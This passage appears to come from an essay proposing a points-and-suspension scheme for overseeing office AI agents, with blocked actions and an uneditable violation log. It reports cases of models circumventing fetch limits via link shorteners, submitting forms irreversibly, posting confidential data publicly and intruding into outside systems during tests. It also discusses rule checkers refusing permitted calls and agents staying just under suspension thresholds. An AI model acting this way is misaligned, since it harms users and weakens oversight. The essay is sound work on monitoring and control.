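| A grave or irreversible action | The software blocks it unless a person approves; an attempt to get around the block suspends the agent at any balance |

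Once an agent reaches 9 points, the operator checks it more closely, which can add points even if its behaviour has not worsened. From then on, the operator should judge the agent by the share of checked actions that were violations.

The last row corresponds to the direct bans that drivers face for the most serious offences. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour, which Anthropic says had minimal real-world impact. In one, Claude used link-shortening services to get around limits on the web pages it could fetch. In an office, that would be a typical 3-point violation. In another, it submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. An office agent can just as easily send a tax authority a form that the operator may be unable to withdraw. Submitting such forms belongs on the list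 of blocked actions, along with deleting records that have no backup and sending confidential files outside the company.

Points are almost useless against violations that are both rare and serious. Mythos Preview sometimes put confidential information on web pages that outsiders could open, to share it with the user's colleagues. At Anthropic's upper limit for the rate of such violations, and assuming one completion per action, the office agent would do this once in nearly seven years, so the points would expire long before the next case. Anthropic responded with technical measures against such transfers and urged outside users not to deploy the model where reckless actions could cause harm that is hard to reverse.

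Blocking can also stop actions that the policy permits. *NOMOS* turns a company's written policy into rules that check each tool call before it runs. In the simulated tasks, this cut violations from 188 to 40 without reducing the agent's activity. But in test runs that had completed their task, the rules would have refused 109 calls, 57 of which a second language model, used as a judge, classified as permitted. Some of those classifications may have been wrong, since *NOMOS* also reports that nearly all the refusals matched a reference set of rules. A short list of forbidden actions, with a person available to approve exceptions, limits this problem.

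### A permanent record beside the balance

The balance determines what the agent may do today, so points have to expire. The operator also needs a permanent record of violations that the agent should not be able to edit. Each entry should list the date, the action, the harm, the cause, the points and any repair. It stays in the record after its points expire, and when a suspension or a return to work changes the balance.

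Some violations are discovered only after their points would have expired. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during hacking tests. A search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of them. Anthropic found the fourth, from January 2026, only in August, in transcripts that the first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. All four incidents came from tests built by the same partner, which had mistakenly left the models connected to the internet. With a 30-day balance, the points for the January case would have expired before anyone discovered it, and the common cause would have been harder to see.

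A permanent record also lets the operator detect steady misconduct that stays just below the suspension threshold. An agent that commits a violation every 11 days never has more than 9 points, so it is never suspended, despite committing 33 violations a year. At the assumed rate, the expected number is 12, and the chance of 33 or more is less than one in a million. The operator could review any agent that reaches 21 violations in a calendar year. Only about 1.3 per cent of agents at the assumed rate would reach 21 by chance.

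If one office agent would make an unauthorised transfer every seven years, a shared record for 1,000 such agents would show one every two or three days.
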